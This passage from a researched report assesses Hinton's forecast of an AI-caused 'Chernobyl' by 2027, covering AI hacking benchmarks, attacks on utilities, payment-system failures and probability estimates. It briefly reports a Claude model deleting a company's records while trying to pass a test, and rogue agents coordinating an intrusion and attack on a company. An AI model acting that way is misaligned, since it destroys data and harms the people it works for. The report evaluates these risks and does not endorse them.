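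*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks based on modern digital substations. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 86% overall. Models were good at reading configuration files and recorded network traffic but worse at changing the settings of a running device, which the researchers simulated in software. On those live tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 60% with ordinary tools and 98% with tools the researchers had built for the purpose. The same tools raised the score of Qwen3.5, a model anyone can download, from 26% to 82%. A lack of suitable software was the models' main limitation, but it is a weak long-term defence because someone only has to write the software once.

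*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October that the security company Frenos had given ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to put together complete attack plans. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time, less often than the best foreign model with freely downloadable weights, which succeeded 36% of the time. These differences are hard to interpret because Frenos did not name the models. Frenos also sells security products to the industry its results are likely to alarm. Nobody carried out the plans, so the test could not show whether they would have worked.

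Downloadable models matter because their makers cannot monitor users or cut them off. In July AISI found that the leading ones performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, then around the end of 2026 anyone would be able to download a model as capable as the one that completed Cooling Tower, with a year left in the period Hinton's forecast covers.

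### Attempts against real utilities

The clearest known case of hackers using AI against a utility comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One target was a city's water and drainage utility. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that the attacker used AI tools to identify the utility's operational technology and try to reach it. The attacker had breached the office network in January but never got control of the industrial network, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*.

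Attacks on US water systems in the summer of 2026 went further. They changed the water pressure in some towns and led officials to advise residents to boil their water, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key part in these attacks. This is good evidence that AI is already helping people attack utilities, but not that an AI agent is doing so alone.

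Around the same time, according to a Telegraph report that Sabin cites, Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown. The incident did not affect the country's wider supply, as expected when a large grid loses a single plant. The type of plant is not public, and Sabin reports no evidence that the attackers used AI there.

### Why many specialists doubt the scenario

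Each utility has its own mix of industrial equipment, with different makers, ages and settings, so an attack that works at one site may fail at the next. Attackers used to need the actual device or long study of its manuals, Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin. This variety is now the weakest part of the sceptics' case, because AI agents are good at reading manuals and experimenting patiently. In PLCBench, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process. The variety still hindered it, as it succeeded in all 12 attempts on one controller but only 6 of 12 on another.

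Utilities also separate their industrial networks from their office networks and the internet. This separation seems to have protected the Mexican water utility. Most tests of AI models don't require the agent to get past it, because they give the agent access at the start. But the separation works only if each utility maintains it. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace listed exposed industrial equipment among the sector's long-standing problems, along with systems that are hard to patch and cannot simply be switched off. The attackers in Poland reached industrial devices at dozens of sites on a single day.

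Operators can also disconnect the computers and run much of a grid by hand, as Ukraine's did, and many protective devices work without any network. None of the tests described above included control room engineers trying to undo the agent's work. But crews who can visit dozens of substations in an evening could not visit hundreds, and a heavily automated utility may have fewer trained staff close enough to send.

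The most serious problem with Hinton's forecast is scale. To black out a large grid, an attacker would normally have to disable many sites within seconds or minutes of one another, and then keep them offline. The state-backed hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid had a strong motive and months to prepare, yet the outages lasted hours. Dragos, which studied the software used in the 2016 attack, judged in 2017 that it could cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days, but not weeks.

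The best reply is that hackers' time helped limit the scale of those attacks, and AI agents reduce how much of it an attack takes. About 700 agents took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. A group that could once study three utilities might now study 50. But the agents would also have to predict how the whole grid would respond. No published test has measured that ability, and the agents could not rehearse on the real grid without risking discovery.

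On this evidence, an attacker with AI could plausibly cause a local outage lasting hours, since people have already done that without AI. Blacking out a whole country for days would take a much larger attack, physical damage or a moment when the grid was unusually fragile. An attack directed by people looks more likely than one by a rogue AI agent. Experts cited in CHIP Online's *Elektrikleri yapay zeka mı kesecek?* (2026) also consider attackers who use AI the greater danger to power systems.

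If such an attack happened, people might not know for some time that AI was involved. In November 2026, a run of failures in the United States, including a nationwide halt to flights, led many people to suspect hackers. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence of an attack and blamed the halt to flights on an upgrade of old equipment. Later that month, *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (Industrial Cyber Brief, 2026) cited a report that raised the possibility that Iran was responsible for the blackouts, but did not confirm the cause.

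ENTSO-E's experts took almost 11 months to publish their final report on the Iberian blackout. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, they still could not fully reconstruct the oscillations that came before it, because the grid had too few of the right measuring instruments. An attack can be easier to recognise, and Ukraine blamed hackers for the 2015 outage within days. Proving that the hackers used AI is harder. In the Mexican case, investigators knew because they had recovered a large collection of the attacker's own material, which they will not always have.

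## How the financial system could stop for a week

A blackout lasting days would stop most electronic payments, but the financial failure Hinton described could also happen with the power on. The financial system is made up of many systems with different owners, and one can fail while the others run. Cards may stop working in shops while banks go on paying each other, or payments between banks may stop without shoppers noticing for a day or more.

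### How a payment travels

Suppose a tenant pays €900 in rent by bank transfer to a landlord who uses a different bank. Her bank checks that she has the money and deducts it from her account. The payment then goes through clearing, in which a clearing house adds up what the banks owe one another and subtracts one debt from the other, a step called netting. If her bank's customers have sent €40 million to the landlord's bank and €38 million has come the other way, her bank owes only the €2 million difference.

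The last step is settlement. Banks keep money called reserves in accounts at the central bank, which now moves €2 million from one bank's account to the other's. Neither bank can reverse a settled payment without the other's agreement. Banks usually don't net large payments between them, so the central bank settles each one separately and in full.

Most of this money passes through a few institutions. In the euro area, banks settle through T2, which the European Central Bank (ECB) runs with the central banks of Germany, France, Italy and Spain. A related system, T2S, settles trades in shares and bonds. The main American system is Fedwire, run by the Federal Reserve. Fedwire handled about $2.8 trillion a day in 2018, and five banks sent nearly half of it, according to *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020). Two private systems, CHIPS for large dollar payments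 and CLS for currency trades, each handled about $1.7 trillion a day before netting. Banks in different countries mostly send their instructions over Swift, a messaging network they jointly own.

When a customer pays by card, their bank approves the purchase within seconds, but the shop usually receives the money a day or more later. Cards can therefore keep working for a while after settlement stops, as long as the banks trust that the money will arrive. Card payments can also fail while settlement continues. In February 2026, criminals attacked the American payment processor BridgePay with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some shops and local governments could take only cash, according to Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*.

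### When one bank cannot pay

Banks pay each other largely with money they have just received. A bank that can receive payments but not send them therefore leaves other banks short of money, even those whose computers work.

Three banks might each have reserves of 10, while A owes B 50, B owes C 50 and C owes A 50. Normally A pays B 10, so B has 20 to pay C, and C then has 30 to pay A. A pays that 30 to B. B then pays C the remaining 30 it owes, C pays A the remaining 20, and A pays B the remaining 10. The banks have paid all 150 with only 30 in reserves, and each has 10 again.

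Now suppose A's outgoing payments fail. B can pay C only the 10 it started with, and C can pay A only 20, which A can't pass on.

| Bank | Owes | Pays normally | Pays if A cannot send | Has left if A cannot send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 30 | 30 |

Only a fifth of the payments go through, and A ends up with all the money. A clearing house would have cancelled the three debts against each other without moving any money, so losing a clearing house can also be serious. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if CHIPS failed and banks sent its payments over Fedwire instead, the extra payments would average about three times the banks' reserves.

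A version of this happened in September 2001. The attacks on the World Trade Center damaged communications in lower Manhattan, and some banks there could not send payments. The Federal Reserve lent banks more than $45 billion the day after the attacks so that other banks could keep making payments.

Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated how far such a failure would spread today. For every business day of 2018, they took the Fedwire payments, removed those sent by one of the five most active banks, and left every other bank's payments unchanged. They counted a bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves were unusually low for that bank, meaning more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days.

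On average, only 6% of the other banks were impaired, but these held 38% of bank assets, because the biggest banks mostly pay each other. The damage was about 63% greater on the worst days than on an average day, though an attacker would need detailed knowledge of banks' payments to choose one of those days. When the researchers removed the payments of all the large and medium-sized banks that used a particular technology supplier, about 60% of the system by assets was impaired.

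An "impaired" bank has unusually low reserves but can still pay, so the 38% is not the share of American banking that would stop. The researchers also tried a version in which banks that noticed a large shortfall stopped paying for the rest of the day. This barely increased the number of impaired banks, but the banks that held back, not counting the one under attack, withheld payments worth about three-quarters of a day's US economic output.

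One of their scenarios lasts five business days, which is close to Hinton's week. By the fifth day, the impaired banks hold almost 60% of assets, 37% of banks have run out of reserves, and the shortfall reaches $1 trillion, up from $122 billion on the first day. The researchers assumed that no one stepped in to help. The Federal Reserve could lend the missing money, and in March 2020 it supplied more than $1 trillion to markets within a month. But it could not tell the attacked bank which customers were waiting for which payments, and that problem is harder to solve than the shortage of money.

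Lloyd's (2023) estimated that an attack on a major payment system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The total is about 3% of one year's world output. In the scenario, hackers strike several financial organisations at once. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* describes the attack as unprecedented and highly sophisticated.

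The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of losses at three levels of severity, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023). The most severe costs $16 trillion. For the mildest, PropertyCasualty360 gives $2.6 trillion and Infosecurity Magazine gives $2.2 trillion. Lloyd's acknowledges that it had few precedents and little public data to work from. Its figure is useful for judging how much damage a successful attack might do, but it assumes that the attack succeeds, which is the point in dispute.

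### How long real outages have lasted

Central banks' payment systems break down fairly often, but they have come back within a day.

| Outage | Cause | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Euro payments, October 2020 | Software defect in a network device | Almost 10 hours |
| Federal Reserve payment services, February 2021 | Maintenance process started by mistake | About 4 hours |
| Euro payments and securities, February 2025 | Broken storage hardware | Nearly 8 hours for payments, 10 for securities |
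| Euro payments, 6 July 2026 | Faulty software update | About 40 minutes |

The Paypers reported the length of the 2020 outage in *ECB to conduct independent review of payments system outage* and the length of the latest one in *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026). PYMNTS reported that the same update had already caused an outage on 29 June in *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* (2026).

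The failure of 27 February 2025 is the most instructive. T2S began to fail at 8:07 a.m. and T2 at 10:15, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails*, a statement by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA. Settlement did not resume until 6 p.m. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025), based on interviews and the ECB's messages to banks, reports that the broken hardware had several backups but none took over. Crisis managers at first blamed errors in a database that the two systems share, and did not find the real cause until the afternoon.

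At 11:30 they opened an emergency channel for critical payments. Banks had to enter each payment by hand, and only a few dozen went through. The two systems normally handle hundreds of thousands a day. Staff worked through the night to clear most of the backlog. More than 15,000 people in Greece, mostly elderly or poor, received their welfare payments late, and many people in Austria waited for salaries and pensions. The next day was payday for many public employees and pensioners across the euro area, so a second day without T2 could have affected millions.

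Much of the financial system kept working. Brussels Signal (2025) reported only minor delays in the ECB's separate system for instant payments. Stock, currency and bond markets seemed to trade normally, according to Cruise and Cooper, although buyers and sellers had to wait for trades to settle.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was broader. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on computers at thousands of businesses, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines worldwide. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, which took some businesses days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Some companies could not get into their payroll systems, and Tronco notes that some workers were paid late as a result. The main central bank payment systems kept running, and stock exchanges opened.

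CrowdStrike's mistake is therefore evidence for both sides. A single supplier can disable computers in many countries within minutes, and the repairs can take far longer than finding the cause. But one of the largest computer failures in history did not stop payments in any country. Shared suppliers remain a weakness. *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a fault at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, caused trouble for customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and other British banks on the same day.

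Attacks cause only a small share of serious failures. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to nocash.ro. System failures accounted for 51% and cybersecurity for 10%, FOW (2026) reported from the same official review. But these figures are a poor guide to the worst case. Unlike a hardware fault, an attacker can interfere with the repair or strike again, and engineers have to make sure the intruder is gone before they restart.

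### Why corrupted records are worse

The longest outage in the table lasted about ten hours, and a week is about 17 times as long. The most likely cause of a week-long outage is damage to the records of who owns what.

When a payment system goes down, its records are still correct. Engineers restart it from the last good state, and the waiting payments go through. If someone has altered the records, a restart brings back the same errors. Engineers must first find when the errors began, and the backup may contain them too, because good systems copy every change to it immediately. Meanwhile, customers have spent money they may not have owned, and other banks have passed it on in payments that are final.

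The ECB's staff faced a milder version of this problem in February 2025. While they believed that the database contained errors, they could not switch to the backup, because they would have copied the errors too. They had to search the transactions for the mistake while the system was offline. The records turned out to be fine, but the suspicion alone delayed them by hours. T2S settled an average of 922,533 transactions a day in 2025, according to the ECB. If errors had gone unnoticed there for three days, staff would have had to check almost 2.8 million transactions, along with everything that banks had done based on them.

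Central bank lending would not fix this because, as Eisenbach and colleagues point out, extra money does not settle which customer a payment belongs to. They add that legal disputes could delay recovery further, and that the authorities might have to declare a bank holiday, closing the banks while the systems are restored.

Many American banks prepare for this by storing a copy of their customers' account records every night in a vault separate from their ordinary network, under an industry scheme called Sheltered Harbor. A bank could use the copy to tell customers what they had the night before the attack, but it would still have to reconstruct the payments made since then. A copy made after the errors began would also contain them.

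### What the rules require

International standards from 2012 require the operators of major payment systems and clearing houses to plan to restore critical systems within two hours of a disruption, and to finish the day's settlement by the end of that day even in extreme circumstances. Ordinary banks have more freedom to set their own targets. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to set recovery targets and test whether they can meet them. British regulators require banks to decide how long customers could go without each important service before the harm became intolerable, and to show that they can restore it in time.

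These rules make a week-long stop less likely because they force firms to buy spare equipment and rehearse, but they do not guarantee a recovery time. In 2025, T2S took about five times as long as the two-hour target to recover, with no attacker involved. The two-hour rule is also poorly suited to corrupted records, since an operator that restarts in a hurry may spread the errors. In their 2016 guidance on cyberattacks, the same standard-setters told operators to use their judgement and not to restart if that would increase the danger. A careful operator might therefore stay closed on purpose after a serious attack.

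### What regulators said about AI in 2026

Financial regulators spent much of 2026 warning about AI and cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Days later, according to Tronco, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks to discuss the risk. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's whole financial system, issued a formal warning about frontier models and rated the cyber risk to the system "severe". The Bank of England published its own report at about the same time, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

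Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that Bailey told firms to prepare for disruption at several companies at once or at a shared supplier. Bailey also said that G20 countries lack systems for managing the release of advanced models, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). Hinton's proposal to test models before release is aimed at the same gap.

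Bailey's emphasis on several companies being affected at once fits the evidence on how payments fail. Banks and central banks have practised for the loss of one institution, but many of these institutions use the same operating systems, cloud companies and security software, so one unknown flaw can expose them all. An AI agent that finds such flaws cheaply makes simultaneous attacks easier to prepare.

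The same agents can help defenders. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, calls frontier models a "game changer" for attackers but adds that they can also help find flaws, detect intruders and respond to attacks faster. But finding a flaw helps defenders only once they install the repair, and repairs can cause failures too. Faulty updates caused the CrowdStrike failure and both of the ECB's outages in the summer of 2026. If AI leads banks to install far more updates much faster, some will probably cause failures even without an attack.

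The International Monetary Fund had already warned in April 2024 that cyber incidents could leave companies short of funds or even insolvent. It said the most extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. That is a large loss for one company but a tiny fraction of the trillions in the Lloyd's scenario.

Central banks are least ready for the period when payments are down. Tronco reports a December survey of 25 central banks in which more than 70% thought that losing their country's biggest payment provider for a day would seriously endanger the financial system. Of the banks surveyed, 92% said offline digital payments were unavailable in their country or available only in limited or proprietary forms. One of the survey's two publishers, Giesecke+Devrient, sells offline payment technology and so has an interest in the finding, but the survey asked only about a one-day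 outage, which is shorter than the week Hinton describes.

### Is a full week plausible?

Whether the financial system could stop for a week depends on how much of it has to stop. One bank could certainly be out of action for that long. In June 2025 a hacker group said it had destroyed the data of Bank Sepah, a large state-owned Iranian bank, and customers reported they could not use their accounts. A week-long failure at one big bank would be a crisis for its customers and a serious problem for other banks, but not a Chernobyl-scale incident as defined here.

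A week without payments across a whole country is harder to cause but not far-fetched. It would probably take damage to the records of the main settlement system or of several large banks. The authorities might then keep the system closed until they could trust the records again. Governments have closed banks for a week or more before. President Roosevelt shut every bank in the United States for a week in March 1933 to stop panicked withdrawals. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in 2015, although people could still pay by card inside the country and withdraw €60 a day in cash. Because governments can keep banks closed even when the technology works, the ten-hour record for technical failures is too optimistic as an upper limit.

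Landymore's summary of Hinton's remarks describes the whole world's financial system stopping for a week, which is much less plausible. Payments in dollars, euros and pounds settle on separate systems run by different central banks. An attacker would have to disable several of these systems at once, or disable something they all depend on that nobody could replace within days. Losing Swift would badly disrupt payments between countries, but people could still make domestic payments such as rent.

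Thieves want payments to work, because they need to move what they steal. The hackers who used false Swift messages to take money from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 depended on banks to carry out the transfers. A government at war, or one that sanctions have already cut off from most foreign banks, has less to lose if payments stop.

A rogue agent could damage records without such a motive. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at a real company while trying to pass a test. But that company did not run a payment system. To stop the financial system, a rogue agent would have to get into banks' core systems and make changes unnoticed, either at enough banks or at one that is central enough. People who intend the damage are the more likely cause of a long stop, as they are with power grids.

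## How likely such an incident is by the end of 2027

Hinton gave his forecast a deadline but no probability, and he did not define an AI "Chernobyl". Depending on the definition, the chance of one by the end of 2027 could be anywhere from very high to a tiny fraction of 1%.

### What would count

A checkable forecast must specify how large the failure must be, how long it must last and how much AI must contribute. The definition of a Chernobyl-scale incident used here sets the size (a country or region) and the length (days). AI's role is harder to define, and accounts of the interview disagree about it. Landymore includes AI systems that act on their own. 凤凰网's *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, limits the forecast to hackers who use AI against critical infrastructure. On that reading, a rogue agent that blacked out France would not count. Hinton is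 very unlikely to have meant this, since he called an intrusion by rogue agents the forerunner of the disaster.

Counting every attack by people who use AI would make the forecast too easy to fulfil. By the end of 2027 most hackers will probably use AI for something, if only to translate a phishing email, so almost any big cyberattack would count, even one in which AI made little difference. A better test is whether the attack would have failed, or done much less damage, without AI. Investigators can rarely prove that, because they would have to know what the same people could have done without it.

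AI could also cause a blackout without any attack. Gartner (2026), a business research company, predicted in February that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. In its example, a model that helps balance a power grid misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. Such a blackout would fit the definition used here because AI would be the cause. It would also be closer than an attack to Chernobyl, where operators lost control of their own reactor. It would not strictly fulfil Hinton's forecast, because he spoke of an attack.

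| Possible event in 2027 | Fits Hinton's words? | Chernobyl-scale incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A rogue agent blacks out a country for three days | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals direct agents that stop a country's payments for a week | Yes | Yes |
| Hackers stop the payments by hand, using AI only to translate emails | Arguably | No, AI made little difference |
| A faulty AI control system cuts off a region for two days | Not strictly | Yes |
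| A rushed repair to a flaw that AI found stops card payments for a day | No | No, too short and too indirect |
| Criminals use AI to shut down one water company for two weeks | No | No, too small |

### What has happened since the warning

No known incident had qualified by early December 2026. In November, a series of computer failures halted US flights, took down Microsoft's services worldwide, and affected customers of the bank Chase. Officials did not blame hackers. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, write that most of these failures seem to have come from attempts to protect systems from future cyberattacks. None of the three stopped power or payments across the country for days.

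AI may still have contributed indirectly, because companies are hurrying to fix their software before attackers can use AI to exploit it. If that counts as "caused by AI", it is much easier to say that Hinton was right.

VandeHei and Allen spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and cybersecurity. All of them expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The best case they described was regular outages in which people might lose access to their bank or to air travel for a day. Such outages would be much less serious than a week without payments.

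### What "we'll see" means as a number

Hinton's forecast covers about 14 months, or 1.16 years. If incidents happen at random, at an average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in that time is

1 − e^(−1.16 × r)

where e is about 2.718. Someone who says "we'll see" an event presumably thinks it at least 90% likely. For that, r has to be about 2, meaning that AI would cause two such disasters a year on average. Even a 50% chance requires about 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months.

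Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico in 2017, the collapse of Venezuela's grid in 2019, a winter storm in Texas in 2021 and the collapse of Cuba's grid in 2024 each caused a power failure of this size, leaving millions of people without electricity for days. The world probably has at least one such failure a year, counting those caused by other severe storms. A 90% forecast therefore implies that AI will soon cause long blackouts or payment failures about as often as bad weather and neglected equipment cause long blackouts now.

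Hackers have a much shorter record. The first cyberattack known to have caused a blackout, in Ukraine, came almost 11 years before Hinton's forecast. No publicly known cyberattack has stopped power or general payments across a country or region for days.

The rate of such incidents could be above zero even though none happened in 11 years. One common statistical convention is to count that record as half an event, which gives a rate of 0.046 a year and a 5% chance of an incident by the end of 2027. The true rate could be higher. At 0.27 a year, there would still be a 5% chance of 11 years without an incident, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 would be 27%.

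AI may of course have changed the rate. Starting from the 5% estimate, the chance grows as follows:

| AI multiplies the rate by | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 13 | 50% |
| 43 | 90% |

### Why the past may be a poor guide

Several smaller changes could multiply into something close to a thirteenfold increase. Aguirre, Gershovich and colleagues (2025) built nine models of how AI affects the risk from cyberattacks through the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. If AI doubled the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one made and the share that succeeded, there would be eight times as many successful attacks. If the same were true of attacks big enough to count here, the chance of one by the end of 2027 would be about 35%.

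Some of these numbers seem to be rising. Attar and Habib (2026) studied cyberattacks for the hedge fund Bridgewater in *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*. They found that attackers' use of "zero-day" flaws, for which no fix is available when an attack begins, had roughly doubled since the release of the first downloadable models that were good at hacking. The average time before attackers exploited publicly known flaws had fallen from a month to 11 days.

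Attar and Habib explain why defenders struggle to keep up even though they have AI too. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, so a defender has to repair them all. Much of the internet runs on open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and volunteers with little money maintain a lot of it. Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was, so any organisation that is slow to install the repair becomes a target. Programmers are also using AI to write millions of lines of new code, which contain new flaws.

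Attackers have also not yet made full use of AI. Attar and Habib say a person usually still directs the attack, but downloadable models are close to the level where this may change. If it does, that would ease the shortage of hackers' time, which has helped limit attacks on grids.

But these figures are mostly about breaking into ordinary software. An attacker who wants to cause a long national blackout also has to reach the industrial network, control the equipment and stop engineers from restoring power. AI could double break-ins without making those later steps easier, and long blackouts would then at most double. Some of the recorded increase may also come from closer attention, since Attar and Habib built their count partly from media coverage and public disclosures.

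A twofold to fourfold increase in the rate seems a reasonable guess, and would put the chance of a Chernobyl-scale incident by the end of 2027 at about 10% to 20%. The guess also has to cover rogue agents and faulty control systems, for which there is almost no record. A risk that high deserves serious preparation, but it is much too low to say that "we'll see" such an incident.

### Other forecasts

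The published forecast closest to Hinton's is much higher than 10% to 20%. On 13 November Attar and Habib wrote that Bridgewater was managing its money assuming a one-in-three chance of "an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". At the same rate, the chance by the end of 2027 would be about 37%. But an attack could destabilise an economy without stopping power or payments for days, for example by disabling a large cloud company. Bridgewater has a reason to be careful because it stands to lose money if it badly misjudges the risk, but an investor may plan around a pessimistic number because the losses from an attack would be so large.

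The British government's National Cyber Security Centre has forecast a much smaller but more likely incident. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reported on 3 November, the day of Hinton's interview, that the agency considered a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware on British infrastructure "highly likely" before 2028. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase normally means about an 80% to 90% chance. The deadline is the same as Hinton's, but an attack on a single company would fulfil the forecast, even if nobody lost power.

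The incident Gartner predicts from misconfigured AI is closer in scale to the one Hinton warns of, but Gartner's announcement gives no probability and leaves unclear whether "by 2028" includes 2028. Gartner sells advice to the security chiefs it is warning, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Surveys of experts cover longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates by experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. If the risk were the same every year, both estimates would imply about a 5% chance over Hinton's 14 months. But the respondents may have expected the risk to change over time,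 and they answered in May and June 2026, before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Another survey with a similar financial threshold produced much higher estimates. MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, reported that experts had considered 24 areas of AI risk. In 18 of them, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable but less tangible damage.

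If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. The experts in the other survey thought a major AI disaster less likely than that even by 2050. The risks overlap, so 85% is too high, but the gap between the two surveys is still large. This may be partly because people tend to give higher probabilities when they judge dangers one at a time than when they judge them together.

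At the other extreme, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports estimates by four leading AI models of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. Their median forecast on 10 September 2026 was 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. A week without payments would fall far short of that death toll, so someone could accept the 0.01% forecast and still agree with Hinton about a blackout.

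Insurers have estimated the damage from a large cyberattack more often than its probability. But in 2015 Lloyd's judged that its American blackout scenario was within the range of 1-in-200-year events that insurers must be able to survive. A 1-in-200-year event has about a 0.6% chance of happening in 14 months, but Lloyd's made that judgement long before AI agents could hack.

### Hinton's record

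Many people take the warning seriously because it comes from Hinton, so his past predictions are relevant. The best known is from a 2016 lecture at a hospital, where he predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading medical scans in about five years. Radiologists still read scans, and The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that AI is now used in almost every part of radiology but that there is still a shortage of radiologists.

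In a June interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton called his forecast about radiologists "a bad prediction" and said he had been "way early". He explained that AI helps radiologists read scans faster and more cheaply, so hospitals do more scans. He had also misunderstood the job, because his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who only read scans, whereas many radiologists also discuss treatment with patients. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

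Hinton was largely right about what the technology would learn to do, but wrong about how quickly it would change a profession he did not know well. The Chernobyl forecast could fail in the same way. AI agents may become as good at hacking as he expects, but separate networks, manual controls and experienced engineers could still keep outages short.

With AI in general, he made the opposite mistake and expected slower progress than occurred. He used to think that artificial general intelligence (AI with humanlike abilities in every area) was 30 to 50 years away. By August 2025 he thought "between five and 20 years" was a reasonable bet, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025). A few months earlier he had said it could arrive in 10 years or less, according to Nolan in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Changing his mind as AI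 improved was sensible, but such large changes suggest that his dates are uncertain by many years, which is too imprecise for a forecast with a 14-month deadline.

One of Hinton's recent predictions did have a short deadline. In December 2025 he said that AI would get even better in 2026 and gain the ability to replace many more jobs (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*). AI did get much better. The part about jobs is harder to check, because an AI model may be able to do a job even if no employer has replaced anyone with it.

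Hinton's best-known estimate, a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes control from people, has no deadline, so it cannot be checked at the end of 2027. He has called it a "wild guess". He told CBS in 2025 that the chance was very likely above 1% and below 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, called the supposed threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023, according to TechSpot.

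### Huang's attack and Hinton's answer

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's predictions on Ezra Klein's podcast on 23 September 2026. When Klein asked about the 10% to 20% estimate, Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions were hurtful (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He worried, for example, that they could scare young people away from college. He also said, "All of his predictions have been wrong."

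Hinton answered in The Guardian on 13 October that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said that nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed the idea of rogue agents learning to talk to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

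Huang was right about the radiologists but wrong to say "all", because AI agents did organise themselves on a message board and attack a company together. His company sells the chips that AI runs on, so he also has a strong interest in public optimism about AI. His point about science is stronger, since there is no record of AI takeovers from which to calculate a probability, but that lack of data does not show that the risk is small.

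Sources differ on what Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate refers to. In 2025, Hinton gave it as the chance of AI taking control. Scribner describes it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, and Constantin as the chance that it wipes out humanity. People could survive a collapse of society, and AI could take control without killing everyone, so the same number should not apply to all three.

The bus comparison is a good argument for caution, because a rough estimate is enough to justify avoiding a terrible outcome. It does not support the forecast Hinton made three weeks later, which was specific and had a date. A 10% chance of a crash is a good reason to avoid a bus, but a prediction that the bus will crash would be wrong nine times out of ten.

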